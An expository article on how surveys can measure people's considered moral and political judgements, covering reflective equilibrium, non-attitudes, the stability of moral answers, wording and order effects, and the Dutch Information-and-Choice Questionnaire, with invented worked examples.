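# How to measure people's considered moral and political judgements in surveys

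## What considered judgements are and why ordinary polls miss them

A *considered judgement* is a moral or political view that someone holds after understanding the issue and weighing the main reasons for and against, under conditions that favour sound judgement. Pollsters have long asked people what they think is fair, right or just, such as how much tax the rich should pay or who should get a scarce medical treatment first. They usually read out a question, offer a few answers and count the replies. The count shows how people respond when a stranger raises the matter without warning, which may be quite different from their considered judgements.

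A considered judgement is a kind of *normative belief*, a belief about what ought to be done or what is just. "Surgeons ought not to earn ten times what nurses earn" is a normative belief. "Surgeons earn more than nurses" is a factual belief, which can be checked against payroll records. "I would rather be a surgeon than a nurse" expresses a taste, and "the pay gap will widen" is a prediction. One person can hold all four at once, and answers to a loosely worded question about surgeons' pay will contain a mix of them.

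In practice, people's moral judgements are mixed with their factual beliefs. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, argue that attitudes to inequality depend on people's ideas of fairness and their beliefs about where inequality comes from. Two people may agree that effort should be rewarded and luck should not, but still have what sounds like a moral dispute over high incomes because they disagree about whether the rich worked for their money or were lucky, which is a question of fact.

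One way around this is to ask about principles. Adriaans and Fourré (2024) distinguish how people judge the distribution they live under from what they think a just distribution would look like, in *Basic Social Justice Orientations (BSJO) Scale*. Respondents in 29 European countries rated statements such as "A society is fair when hard-working people earn more than others." Someone can agree with that statement and still believe that hard work goes unrewarded in her own country.

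### Rawls and reflective equilibrium

The philosophical idea of a considered judgement owes most to John Rawls, who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted to know which of our moral reactions moral theory should start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he set three conditions. The person judging must be able to reach the right decision, which includes being reasonably well informed. She must be in a fit state to do so, not frightened or upset. And she must want to get it right, which is easier if she has nothing to gain or lose. Rawls also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly. Another encyclopedia entry with the same title, *Reflective Equilibrium*, adds judgements that change over time to those set aside.

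Considered judgements are a starting point for further reflection. Suppose someone is confident that a worker who slows down after an injury should keep the same wage, but is also drawn to the principle that pay should follow output. To resolve the conflict, she can drop the principle, add an exception to it, or decide that she was wrong about the injured worker. Rawls called the end state of such adjustments *reflective equilibrium*, in which her principles and judgements agree because she has revised each in light of the other. In the "wide" version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this wider process. He also held that any judgement can be revised, and called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points".

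Rawls's conditions for a starting judgement do not require that a person has heard the arguments. People consider those later, when they adjust their judgements. Wide reflective equilibrium requires them to consider all the arguments, which no interview could supply. A survey researcher who wants people to have weighed the *main* reasons therefore needs a standard between these two, and has to decide which reasons are the main ones.

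The confidence condition can also be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but unsure about both. Discarding his hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might have corrected the rest. A pollster who counts only strongly held opinions runs the same risk. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a good answer either, since a calm, informed and disinterested person can still be confident and badly wrong.

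### Mass opinion and public judgement

The American commercial pollster Daniel Yankelovich drew a similar contrast. In *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice* (2004), he described "raw opinion" as the view of people who have given a subject ten minutes. He repeatedly found that such people have unstable, contradictory preferences and have not taken in the consequences. He used *public judgement* for what people reach once they have worked through these flaws. In his book *Coming to Public Judgment*, he had called raw opinion *mass opinion*.

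Yankelovich's main example was President Clinton's health care plan. Across some 17 polls, support averaged 71 per cent. It fell to 34 per cent when interviewers pressed people on how firmly they held the view and people began to realise that the plan had costs and inconveniences. Yankelovich complained, surely rightly, that someone who reads two polls, each reporting 70 per cent, cannot tell which figure would hold up under such questioning. The fall shows that much of the initial support was not firmly held. It is less clear that 34 per cent was the public's judgement, because an interviewer who dwells on a plan's drawbacks pushes answers in one direction.

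Yankelovich thought his profession had greatly exaggerated the role of information in helping people reach considered judgements. He believed that coming to a judgement takes emotional as well as intellectual work, which can take weeks on some issues and took centuries on others, such as slavery. If he was right, a survey can at best speed up part of the process.

Question wording alone can make the public appear to have made up its mind. *Three Schools of Thought on “Public Opinion” Measures* (Moore, 2011) describes a split-sample experiment on whether New York should expand its bicycle lanes. One wording produced a substantial majority in favour, with only 4 per cent giving no opinion. With the other, a little over a fifth were in favour, about as many were against, and just over half had no meaningful opinion. Moore considers the second result more realistic because 40 per cent of respondents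 had paid little or no attention to the issue. The survey methodologist Howard Schuman replied that it is hard to know which wording would better predict a referendum. Moore's choice seems to be the better description of the public's state of mind, but his preferred question only separates people who have an opinion from people who have none. It doesn't measure how much thought people gave the issue before forming their opinion.

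An honest answer is not necessarily a considered judgement either. *Ascertaining True Attitudes in Survey Research* (Bond, 2022), a guide for US government analysts, defines a true attitude as an honestly held predisposition that reflects the respondent's own sense of how the world is. A person can hold such an attitude without ever having examined it.

Moore recounts a case from the pollster Patrick Murray about Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey senator seeking re-election at 84. Most respondents who were told his age said he was too old to run, while most of those who were not told said he wasn't. Murray objected that the informed answers no longer described what voters thought, and that pollsters who publish such answers should say so. Murray's point applies to any survey of considered judgements, because its results estimate what people would think under better conditions and may be a poor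 guide to the next election.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, provided nothing relevant has changed. *Validity* is the degree to which it measures what the researcher set out to measure. The University of Iowa's *IMRF Measurement Module* (2022) stresses that both terms apply to scores, and that validity also applies to how people interpret and use them. On this view, it is a mistake to call a questionnaire itself valid, because the same answers may be good evidence of what people say offhand but bad evidence of what they would say after thought.

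Trochim, in *Reliability & Validity*, pictures a target whose centre is what the researcher wants to measure, with one shot for each respondent. Shots that cluster tightly away from the centre are reliable but not valid. For example, a man might answer "just" every time he is asked about fair pay because he thinks the question is about how employers set wages. Shots that scatter evenly around the centre are wrong for most individuals but right on average, so the group estimate is valid even though the single answers are unreliable. This could happen if people marked their views on a scale from 0 to 10 and each mark strayed a point or two in either direction.

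Mislevy (1994) points out in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* that whether validity requires reliability depends on how reliability is defined. Validity is possible without reliability if the term means a particular statistical coefficient, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion someone draws from it.

Respondents in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia answered the European justice items twice, roughly half a year apart. Adriaans and Fourré report test-retest coefficients between 0.32 and 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These are low by the standards of diagnostic testing, though the researchers note that the gap between interviews was long. When they sorted the answers into agree, disagree and neither, between 60 and 82 per cent matched. The country averages stayed largely the same even though many individual answers changed.

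Errors in answers to yes-or-no questions do not necessarily cancel out, so the averages may be wrong. In an invented example, 70 people in 100 think a practice unjust, 30 think it just, and everyone ticks the wrong box one time in five. Then 14 of the 70 answer "just" and 6 of the 30 answer "unjust", so the pollster counts 62 per cent "unjust". If she repeats the poll next month, she will again count about 62 per cent. The total is steady but about eight points too low, even though only about 68 of the 100 people gave the same answer both times.

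### Talent and earnings

The question "Is it just that people born with greater talent earn more?" raises most of these difficulties. It requires little technical knowledge, and philosophers have given it confident and incompatible answers. Rawls called it "one of the fixed points of our considered judgments" that nobody deserves his place in the distribution of native endowments. Freiman and Nichols recount in *Is Desert in the Details?* that many philosophers go on to hold that people cannot deserve unequal rewards that stem from unequal luck. The political philosopher David Miller disagrees. He argues that we do not first ask how a musician came by her skill when we admire it, and that our sense of what she deserves follows our admiration. Both sides appeal to what "we" think, and Freiman and Nichols observe that claims about how widely people share an intuition are empirical.

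Survey questions about talent and income need careful wording. Bertram (2004), in *Rawls against desert*, argues that Rawls's remark concerns the choice of an economic system for a whole society, and leaves open whether talented people should earn more within it. Some of the philosophers who replied to him read Rawls more strongly. On either reading, "nobody deserves to be born talented" is a different claim from "nobody deserves the extra income", and neither amounts to "the extra income is unjust". Rawls himself could accept higher pay for the talented under a system that works to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Weinzierl (2016), in *Popular Acceptance of Inequality due to Brute Luck*, quotes the libertarian Robert Nozick, who thought people were entitled to their natural assets and what flows from them, whether or not the assets are morally arbitrary. So a follower of Rawls and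 a follower of Nozick could both answer that the extra income is just.

Some political theorists, including Miller, want to know how the public answers such questions because they think a theory of justice should be tested partly against everyday beliefs. Others deny that public opinion has this kind of authority. Policymakers have a more practical interest. The economist Weinzierl, for example, addresses tax advisers who want their reforms to fit the public's views. He asked American respondents to divide the cost of a project between two people when luck alone decided who gained more from it. More than three quarters chose not to make the two equally well off, although doing so would have wasted nothing. This result is evidence against the idea that everyone wants to cancel out luck. But the whole questionnaire took about ten minutes, the amount of thought Yankelovich associated with raw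 opinion.

AI developers have joined them more recently. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a 2023 project in which the AI company Anthropic used public input to write principles for training a language model. Participants in the survey for *Beyond Preferences* (2026) said which of two such sets of principles they preferred personally, and which they preferred for governing AI behaviour across the US population. *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises the prior question of whose judgements should decide which answers are better, and warns that a single moderate answer can hide several groups with incompatible views.

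### Four people who give the same answer

In this invented example, a pollster asks four people the talent question, and all of them tick "Yes, it is just".

| What the respondent is thinking | What the tick stands for | How an interviewer might find out |
|---|---|---|
| "Talent is luck, but people own their abilities and may keep what others freely pay for them." | A settled moral view | Put the best opposing argument and ask again later |
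| "I've never thought about it. Yes, I suppose." | A guess | Reword the question, or repeat it next month |
| "Rare skills fetch a higher price. That is how markets work." | A factual belief about wages | Ask whether the result is fair, apart from how it comes about |
| "Some people are born lucky. Nothing can be done about it." | Resignation | Ask what he would think if there were a workable alternative |

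A table of results doesn't distinguish these four kinds of answer, and the mixture can decide which side appears to have won. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 58 people in 100 answer "just" and 42 "unjust". Of the 58, 22 hold a settled moral view, 14 are guessing, 13 are describing markets and 9 are resigned. If guessers split evenly, another 14 of them are among the 42. The newspaper would report a clear majority for "just", but only 22 people would hold a settled view that the higher earnings are just, against as many as 28 with the opposite view.

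A second interview will expose some of the guesses, which researchers call *non-attitudes*. It does little about the other two problems, because a person who is describing markets this month, or who sees no alternative, will probably answer the same way next month. More information may help the guesser form a view, but the person describing markets might only describe them more accurately. He needs a question that he cannot mistake for one about economics. The resigned respondent may need some reason to believe that things could be different before his answer shows what he thinks is just.

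## Whether people give the same moral answer twice

Pollsters can check whether respondents were guessing by asking them the same questions again. The American political scientist Philip Converse used interviews in which the same voters answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse concluded in 1964 that many of them had no opinion because they had never thought about the issue, and had picked an answer only because someone asked. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

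Converse proposed that people fell into two groups on the question of whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business. One group had opinions that never changed, and everyone else answered at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between the first and second interviews was answering at random, and their second answer should not predict their third. The correlation between those two answers was 0.004. Among people who had not switched, the model implied a correlation of 0.47, and he found 0.49. The model fitted his other questions less well, and he supposed that a few people really were changing their minds on those.

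### Too many thoughts instead of none

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offered a rival explanation. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a *consideration*, and argue that most people hold considerations on both sides. When an interviewer asks a question, people average over whichever considerations come to mind, and those they have thought about recently come to mind more easily. One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention education. Converse's model would class this teacher as a random answerer, even though the teacher had a definite reason both times.

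Zaller and Feldman used a survey in which interviewers asked people twice, a month apart, what came to mind on three policy questions. People whose remarks divided evenly between the two sides gave the same answer both times in 50 to 63 per cent of cases, not much better than chance, compared with 73 to 96 per cent for people whose remarks all favoured one side. The evenly divided groups had only 7 to 16 people each, so their exact figures are unreliable. But conflict within a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answer. People thought of different things on different days, and often did not notice that they disagreed with themselves.

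If Converse is right, some people will always give the same answer to a repeated question and the rest will answer at random, however the question is worded. On Zaller and Feldman's account, most people lean towards one answer, but depart from it more often the more evenly their considerations are balanced. Anything that brings one consideration to mind will then shift answers in a predictable direction.

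### Estimating how many people have a settled view

Converse's model is useful to pollsters because it turns two interviews into an estimate of how many people hold settled views. Suppose a share p of respondents have a settled view and always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The remaining 1 − p answer at random, so half of them repeat their earlier answer by luck. The share of people who agree with themselves is then

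A = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, and so p = 2A − 1.

With Converse's thirteen in twenty, A is 0.65 and p is only 0.30.

In a hypothetical poll of 100 people, 83 give the same answer twice, and 60 say "yes" in each round. The agreement rate A is 0.83, so the settled share p is 0.66, which means 66 people have a settled view and 34 are guessing. About 17 of the guessers say "yes" by chance in each round. That leaves 43 "yes" answers among the 66 settled people, or about 65 per cent.

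This correction depends heavily on the assumption that guessers split evenly. If they instead say "yes" seven times in ten because agreeing is easier, they match their own earlier answers 58 per cent of the time, p falls to about 0.60, and the "yes" share among settled people is about 53 per cent. In that case, the raw figure of 60 per cent was too high, and the standard correction raised it further.

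Other assumptions can fail too. People who remember last month's answer and repeat it will raise A, while people who change their minds after learning something, or who tick the wrong box by mistake, will lower it. In the earlier invented poll with the wrongly ticked boxes, the formula would give only about 36 settled people, although all 100 had a settled view.

The formula also assumes that there are two kinds of people, and two interviews are not enough to test this. If everybody instead leaned towards one answer and gave it about 91 per cent of the time, the agreement would be the same 83 per cent. The table compares the two possibilities, again with invented figures.

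| Number of interviews | Same answer every time if 66% are settled and the rest guess | Same answer every time if everyone leans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% |
| 10 | 66% | 37% |

A third interview does not help to distinguish guessing from leaning. Converse's near-zero correlation among people who switched answers is consistent with both, at least for yes-or-no questions. This is because, if people's leans are constant, those who said "yes" and then "no" are no more likely to say "yes" the third time than those who said "no" and then "yes". Converse considered whether his random answerers might be people in perfectly balanced conflict, and dismissed the idea as absurd. But he would have needed many more interviews to tell guessing from leaning.

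### Moral questions asked again

Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked 122 adults about dilemmas in which someone must sacrifice one thing of value to save another, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They asked the same questions again at least eight days later. People's average answers across five dilemmas correlated at 0.66 between the two sessions.

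Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023) put six such dilemmas twice, about a week apart, to 288 people from Britain and the United States. It also found a figure of 0.66, but for answers to single dilemmas, whereas Helzer's is for averages. Respondents used a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On a typical dilemma, 49 per cent moved at least one point and 14 per cent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The share who crossed ranged from 8 per cent on a transplant case to 20 per cent on another dilemma. Almost half of the respondents did not cross on any of the six.

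In Rehren (2020), *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, answers to two questionnaires about general moral matters were about as stable as answers to dilemmas. This suggests that when people change their answers to trolley problems, it isn't just because the problems are strange and people are unsure what to make of them.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their respondents back for a third round. The odds of changing again were about three times as high for people who had already changed once, whereas someone who had found a better argument should stick with the new answer. Only 16 per cent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and these people accounted for about a sixth of the changes. Both results suggest that people weren't revising their answers for good reasons, although the second relies on self-reports, which the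 researchers acknowledge are weak evidence. The results don't settle whether Converse or Zaller is right, because both would expect the same people to keep changing.

A study with many more repetitions helps to decide this question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They tested whether people's answers were stable because developers train AI tools on such choices, usually after asking each question once. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependants. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled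 to make them harder to recognise.

When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, individuals made their usual choice more than 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial choices, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, so these figures show less consistency than they might seem to. A person who makes her usual choice 86 per cent of the time will give the same answer on two random occasions about 76 per cent of the time.

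The spread of scores fits Zaller's account better than Converse's, because most of the people who changed their answers seem to have leaned towards one answer. On each controversial choice, between 15 and 23 people always gave the same answer, and another 20 to 25 made their usual choice about 80 or 90 per cent of the time. People who were guessing would almost never be that consistent, since a coin tossed twenty times lands on the same side sixteen or more times in only about one run in a hundred.

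Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight he or she gave to each feature, and used those weights to score the patients. The closer two patients' scores were, the more often the person's answer changed. Carelessness explains the changes less well. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, and on the controversial choices they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The sample was small. Of the 82 people recruited, 52 completed enough choices for the analysis, and none had anything at stake.

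### Order and wording

If people answer from whatever comes to mind, a pollster can change their answers by changing what they think of first. Bartels (2003) describes an American experiment from 1950 in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*. When interviewers asked whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States, 36 per cent of people said yes. In another group, who were first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, 73 per cent said communist reporters should be allowed. The earlier question presumably made people think that the same rule should apply to both sides.

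Order effects are stronger for some people than for others. Zaller and Feldman cite research in which question order moved the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an important issue by 19 percentage points on average, and did not move other people's answers at all. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of experiments, concludes that order probably affects judgements of borderline moral dilemmas, while some dilemmas produce the same verdict wherever they appear. People also seem readier to become stricter in a later judgement than to become more lenient. The review found signs that journals had favoured positive results, though probably not enough to explain away the order effect. It also found that the evidence didn't support the well-known claim that disgusting smells or film clips make people judge others more severely. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found order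 effects among philosophers too.

The best overall estimate of the effect of wording comes from McDonald and colleagues (2021), who pooled experiments that described the same outcome either positively or negatively, for example as lives saved or lives lost. The two groups' judgements differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for unpublished null results. If wording had no effect, a random person who saw the more favourable wording would give a more favourable judgement than a random person from the other group half the time. With an effect of 0.50, this would happen about 64 per cent of the time, and with an effect of 0.22, about 56 per cent.

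The choice of moral term seems to matter less. In *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010), people judged 15 cases using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They were somewhat more willing to call an act wrong than forbidden, but the differences were small.

Showing cases side by side can reverse which one people judge worse, not just shift the average rating. *Moral preference reversals*, by Sager and colleagues, reports experiments in which people who rated two acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When they saw the two acts together, they judged the indirect killing worse.

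Most of this research compares different groups of people, so it cannot show how many individuals would change their answer. If 60 per cent approve under one wording and 50 per cent under another, perhaps one person in ten would switch, or perhaps 30 per cent would switch one way and 20 per cent the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong made this objection in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and tested the same people twice on four kinds of framing. Their results strengthened the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

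### What a changed answer means

People who change their answers may still have a real view, though some do not. Uninformed answers about carbon storage, which researchers call *pseudo-opinions*, can shift for trivial reasons. In the reporters experiment, by contrast, people who had just thought about American reporters gave a different answer because they had noticed a relevant reason, and Bartels suspects that most observers would find their answer the more legitimate of the two. He concludes that citizens have real attitudes, but that these do not add up to a definite preference on every policy question.

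*Fallible but improvable* (2026) comes closer to separating moral correction from noise. In its experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then rated them again. They gave unequal ratings to 62 per cent of the pairs in the first round. In the second round, 63 per cent of those gaps narrowed and 7 per cent widened.

Some of the narrowing would have happened anyway, because a gap that arises from a random slip tends to shrink on the next attempt. Two other results are harder to explain by chance. The total gap across all five pairs, including those that matched at first, fell from 5.16 to 3.16 points out of a possible 25, whereas pure noise would have left it roughly unchanged. It also fell further when people saw both cases on one screen (by 38 per cent on average) than when they saw them one after the other (23 per cent). People were apparently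 comparing the cases and trying to treat them alike, although 30 per cent of the unequal pairs kept exactly the same gap. Their second answers weren't necessarily better, since someone can remove an inconsistency by abandoning the sounder of two judgements.

Other people change their answers because they are torn, or because they think the two options are equally good. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who sees no difference between two patients may pick one on one day and the other on another, while following the same rule both times.

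In an invented example, a respondent is asked in March and again in April, "Is it just that people born with greater talent earn more?" In March she thinks of a gifted surgeon whose patients gladly pay him, and says yes. In April she has just seen her cousin, who works hard as a cleaner and could never have become a surgeon, and she says no. She accepts both reasons, and might give either answer even after years of thought. Converse's formula would count her as guessing, but it would be more accurate to record that she is divided and what divides her.

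Asking a question several times, and asking for reasons each time, could show a pollster whether someone who changes their answer has learned something, is torn or is guessing. Someone who has learned something should mention it and then stay with the new answer. Someone who is torn will probably return to the same few reasons but weigh them differently on different days. Someone who is guessing may have no reason, or a new one every time. The method can fail because people can invent reasons for an answer and can also hold views that they cannot put into words. Zaller came to think that his later book about public opinion had underrated views that citizens may be unable to articulate when a survey prompts them.

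### Steady answers without thought

A stable answer is also poor evidence that someone has considered the question. A man may have learned from his father that talented people deserve their higher pay, and repeated it for thirty years without thinking it through. He will give the same answer in each repeat interview, and he may also keep it when someone argues against it. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that people tend to keep attitudes they see as moral even when those attitudes are directly challenged. Because his answer would be just as stable if he had weighed the arguments, repeating the question cannot show whether he has.

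Repeating a question is even less informative when the wording stays the same, because that repeats any bias in the wording. In three successive years, American interviewers asked one sample whether the country spent too little on "welfare" and another whether it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Bartels reports that 20 to 25 per cent said "too little" to the first question each year, and 63 to 65 per cent to the second. A pollster who had used only one wording would have seen a steady figure and had no reason to doubt it.

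## Telling respondents the options and their consequences before they choose

If people would otherwise answer a question without having considered it, a survey can first give them information to consider. In the early 1980s, the Dutch researchers Peter Neijens, Jan de Ridder and Willem Saris designed a questionnaire that does this. They called it the Choice Questionnaire, and later researchers renamed it the *Information-and-Choice Questionnaire* (ICQ). Respondents read about the options and the consequences of each, rate every consequence, and then choose an option.

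### The Dutch energy survey of 1983

The Dutch government organised a national debate about how to generate electricity because it faced strong opposition to nuclear power outside parliament. In *An instrument for collecting informed opinions*, Neijens, De Ridder and Saris (1992) describe the ICQ they designed for the debate. A steering committee with members from parties that disagreed about nuclear power ran the debate. It consulted action groups, held public hearings on the controversial points, and had the final say over what respondents would read.

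In the questionnaire, respondents had to choose three of six options: fixed extra amounts of gas, oil, coal, nuclear power and wind energy, plus a programme of energy conservation. Any three would supply enough electricity. Each option had a card with six to nine statements about its effects on matters such as costs, health and the environment. The card for gas, for example, mentioned that gas sales would bring the treasury extra money and that world supplies would last another 40 or 50 years. Where experts disagreed, the statement gave their different views, and the back of the card explained the dispute.

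An interviewer took each respondent through a practice example and left the booklet with them for a week. Respondents first marked any consequence they thought unimportant. They classed each of the others as an advantage or a disadvantage and rated its size with a number, where 400 meant neither great nor small. Then they added up the advantages and the disadvantages of each option and made their choice. The instructions did not cover how to use the totals.

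Neijens and his co-authors call a choice *consistent* if the respondent picks the options with the highest totals of advantages minus disadvantages. In this invented example, a town must choose between a bypass and more buses, and one resident rates the consequences from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage), the simpler scale used in later ICQs.

| Option | Consequences and ratings | Total |
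|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Shorter journeys +8; new jobs +5; two families must leave their homes −9 | +4 |
| More buses | Fewer cars in town +5; higher local tax −3 | +2 |

Her choice is consistent if she chooses the bypass but not if she chooses the buses. Respondents to the Dutch survey picked three options from six, which can be done in 20 ways, so a random choice would have been consistent one time in 20.

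### Did people use the information?

Neijens and colleagues report that 80.7 per cent of people who received the booklet completed every task, and that those who did were only slightly younger and better educated than the population. Of those who finished, 68 per cent made a consistent choice, which is about 55 per cent of everyone who received a booklet.

The researchers also gave smaller groups less help, to find out which parts of the procedure mattered.

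| What people did before choosing | Choices that matched their ratings | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at once, without information | 37% | 300 |
| Read the information as a continuous text | 48% | 299 |
| Read the separate statements and rated each one | 57% | 300 |
| Rated each statement and added up the totals | 68% | 1,243 |

Each step seems to add about ten points, and Neijens and his co-authors conclude that information alone is not enough. But the four figures come from three separate samples that went through different procedures. The first and third rows describe the same 300 people, who chose in an interview, took the information home, rated it and chose again. People in the last row had made no earlier choice. Someone who has already told an interviewer that she prefers coal may be reluctant to change her answer, which could explain part of the last 11 points. Sampling error can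 also easily make two groups of 300 differ by up to eight points, and the gain from rating the statements was nine.

The 37 per cent figure shows how often the choice people made before learning about the consequences happened to agree with their later, informed ratings. It does not show that the other 63 per cent were confused, because their choices could not reflect ratings they had yet to make.

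Supporters of the method have sometimes quoted figures more favourable than the published ones. *The Choice Questionnaire*, a summary from the Sociometric Research Foundation, whose associates developed the method, reports consistency of more than 70 per cent with the full procedure and 30 per cent with information alone, whereas the published figures are 68 and 48 per cent.

When the 300 people chose for the second time, 48 per cent changed at least one of their three options. Some would probably have done so without reading anything, as people often do when asked a question again, and the study had no group that chose twice without information. But random switching probably doesn't explain all of the change, because the overall distribution of choices also shifted. People without information had chosen coal and oil, the familiar fuels, more often than people who completed the full ICQ,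 and conservation, wind and nuclear power less often.

Most people seem to have judged the statements about consequences one by one, rather than rating them to suit an option they already favoured. Someone who already favoured nuclear power might rate everything on its card generously, and her choice would then match her ratings only because she had made up her mind beforehand. If many people had done this, ratings of different consequences of the same option should have risen and fallen together, but the average correlation between them was just 0.20.

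Critics also worried that people who spend an evening on a booklet about energy might change their choices because they have given the subject more attention, or because they know they are taking part in an unusual survey. Vlek argued in *Keuze-enquête met informatiebeoordeling. Een weerwoord aan Neijens, De Ridder en Saris* that crucial assumptions behind the method still needed experimental tests.

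The psychologist Dancker Daamen and two colleagues published such a test in 1997, which De Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006) describe in *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation of six CO2 capture*. Everyone completed the same ICQ about six ways of generating electricity, but one group read a more favourable description of coal plants that remove their carbon dioxide and a less favourable description of gas plants, while the other group read the reverse. More people chose each option when its description was more favourable. Both groups had done the same work and paid the same attention, so the information must have made the difference. This answers the critics, but it also means that whoever writes the descriptions can influence the result.

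### Who benefits from the procedure

An ICQ requires a lot of reading, which may suit some people better than others. Van Knippenberg and Daamen (1996), in *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys*, studied this with 991 Dutch respondents, who chose two of six energy options, with only ten pairs possible. A computer added up their scores. Among the most educated, 55 per cent chose the pair with their own highest total, compared with 46 per cent of the least educated. People who cared more about energy issues also chose their highest-scoring pair more often, by 54 to 47 per cent.

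Two months later, 202 respondents faced the same choice again without the information. Of the two options each had chosen, the most educated changed an average of 0.51, the middle group 0.77 and the least educated 1.13. Someone who picked one of the ten pairs at random both times would change 1.24 on average. So the least educated were only slightly more stable than random choosers, even though they had read and rated all the consequences the first time.

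This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an ICQ leaves people with settled views, though the groups were small. No comparison group skipped the ICQ, so we can't tell whether it made anyone's answers more stable. Van Knippenberg and Daamen acknowledge that educated people may hold steadier preferences whatever questionnaire they complete.

The less educated respondents reported that the ICQ had changed their opinions more, although their choices followed their ratings less closely. Van Knippenberg and Daamen warn against relying on such reports, because people may misjudge how much their views have changed or not want to admit it.

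*Helping citizens decide in referendums* (2009), a study of the 2005 Dutch referendum on the European Constitution, reports more encouraging results. Many of the 340 respondents knew little about the treaty and had inconsistent preferences. Completing an ICQ made their preferences more consistent, and politically less sophisticated people gained the most. This is compatible with the energy survey, since people who start far behind can gain a lot and still not catch up.

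### Opinions about things people have never heard of

The ICQ's supporters argue that asking people without informing them first is often worse. In *Pseudo-opinions on CCS technologies*, Daamen, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues (2009) asked 327 Dutch people about six technologies that combine fossil fuels with carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide and keeps it underground. Only 62 per cent could identify carbon dioxide as a greenhouse gas. For each technology, between 40 and 56 per cent of the sample said they had never heard of it but still graded it out of ten, although they could have answered "no opinion".

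The respondents then read a short text about global warming and how storage could help, and graded the technologies again about twelve minutes after the first time. The correlations between first and second grades were mostly about 0.35, which is lower than most of the correlations for moral dilemmas over a week or more. In a second survey, 300 people did a slightly annoying task instead of reading the text, and their average grades for four of the six technologies fell. The researchers suspect the task put people in a worse mood.

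A separate sample of 995 people completed an ICQ about the same technologies. They rated eight to twelve aspects of each one before grading it. The table shows their average grades beside those from the first survey.

| Technology, with carbon storage | No information | After the short text | After the ICQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from gas in fuel cells | 6.08 | 6.38 | 6.51 |
| Hydrogen from gas for vehicles | 6.11 | 6.22 | 6.46 |
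| Hydrogen from gas in large plants | 6.23 | 6.50 | 6.35 |
| Hydrogen from coal | 5.83 | 6.37 | 6.27 |
| Modern coal-fired power stations | 5.72 | 6.22 | 6.23 |
| Methane from coal beds | 5.61 | 6.45 | 5.94 |

Daamen and colleagues call the uninformed grades "totally worthless" for predicting what the public will think later, which seems right for individuals but too strong for the averages. The uninformed grades ranked the three gas technologies above the three coal technologies, and ranked those three in the same order as the ICQ did. Perhaps people guessed from the labels that gas was cleaner. The short text distorted the ranking more. It raised methane from coal beds from last place to second, whereas people who rated its consequences in detail also ranked it last. A few sentences in favour of a whole class of technologies may therefore be worse than no information, at least for comparing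 them.

Researchers have also compared the ICQ with focus groups, in which people discuss the issue. *Scrutinizing the impact of CCS communication on opinion quality* (Daamen, Terwel and colleagues, 2011) compares the two methods in six countries. *A comparison of techniques used to collect informed public opinions about CCS* (Ter Mors, Terwel and colleagues, 2013) reports that ICQ respondents and focus group participants received the same facts, and that the ICQ produced more consistent, stable and confident opinions. The focus groups also did fairly well.

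### Consistent choices can still be mistaken

In the bypass example, the resident might have given shorter journeys +8 because she thought she would save half an hour, when she would really save three minutes. Her choice would match her ratings perfectly but still be based on a mistake. Using the consistency score also assumes that her ratings express what she cares about and that adding them up is the right way to decide.

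Adding up her ratings is especially doubtful when a moral principle is involved. Suppose she chooses the buses because she thinks it wrong to force families out of their homes to save drivers time, however many drivers would benefit. Under the researchers' rule, her choice is inconsistent because the bypass has the higher total. The fault is in the scale, which stops at −9, so enough small advantages can outweigh any wrong. In the 1983 survey she could have written as large a number as she liked, but she would still have had to express a principle as a quantity.

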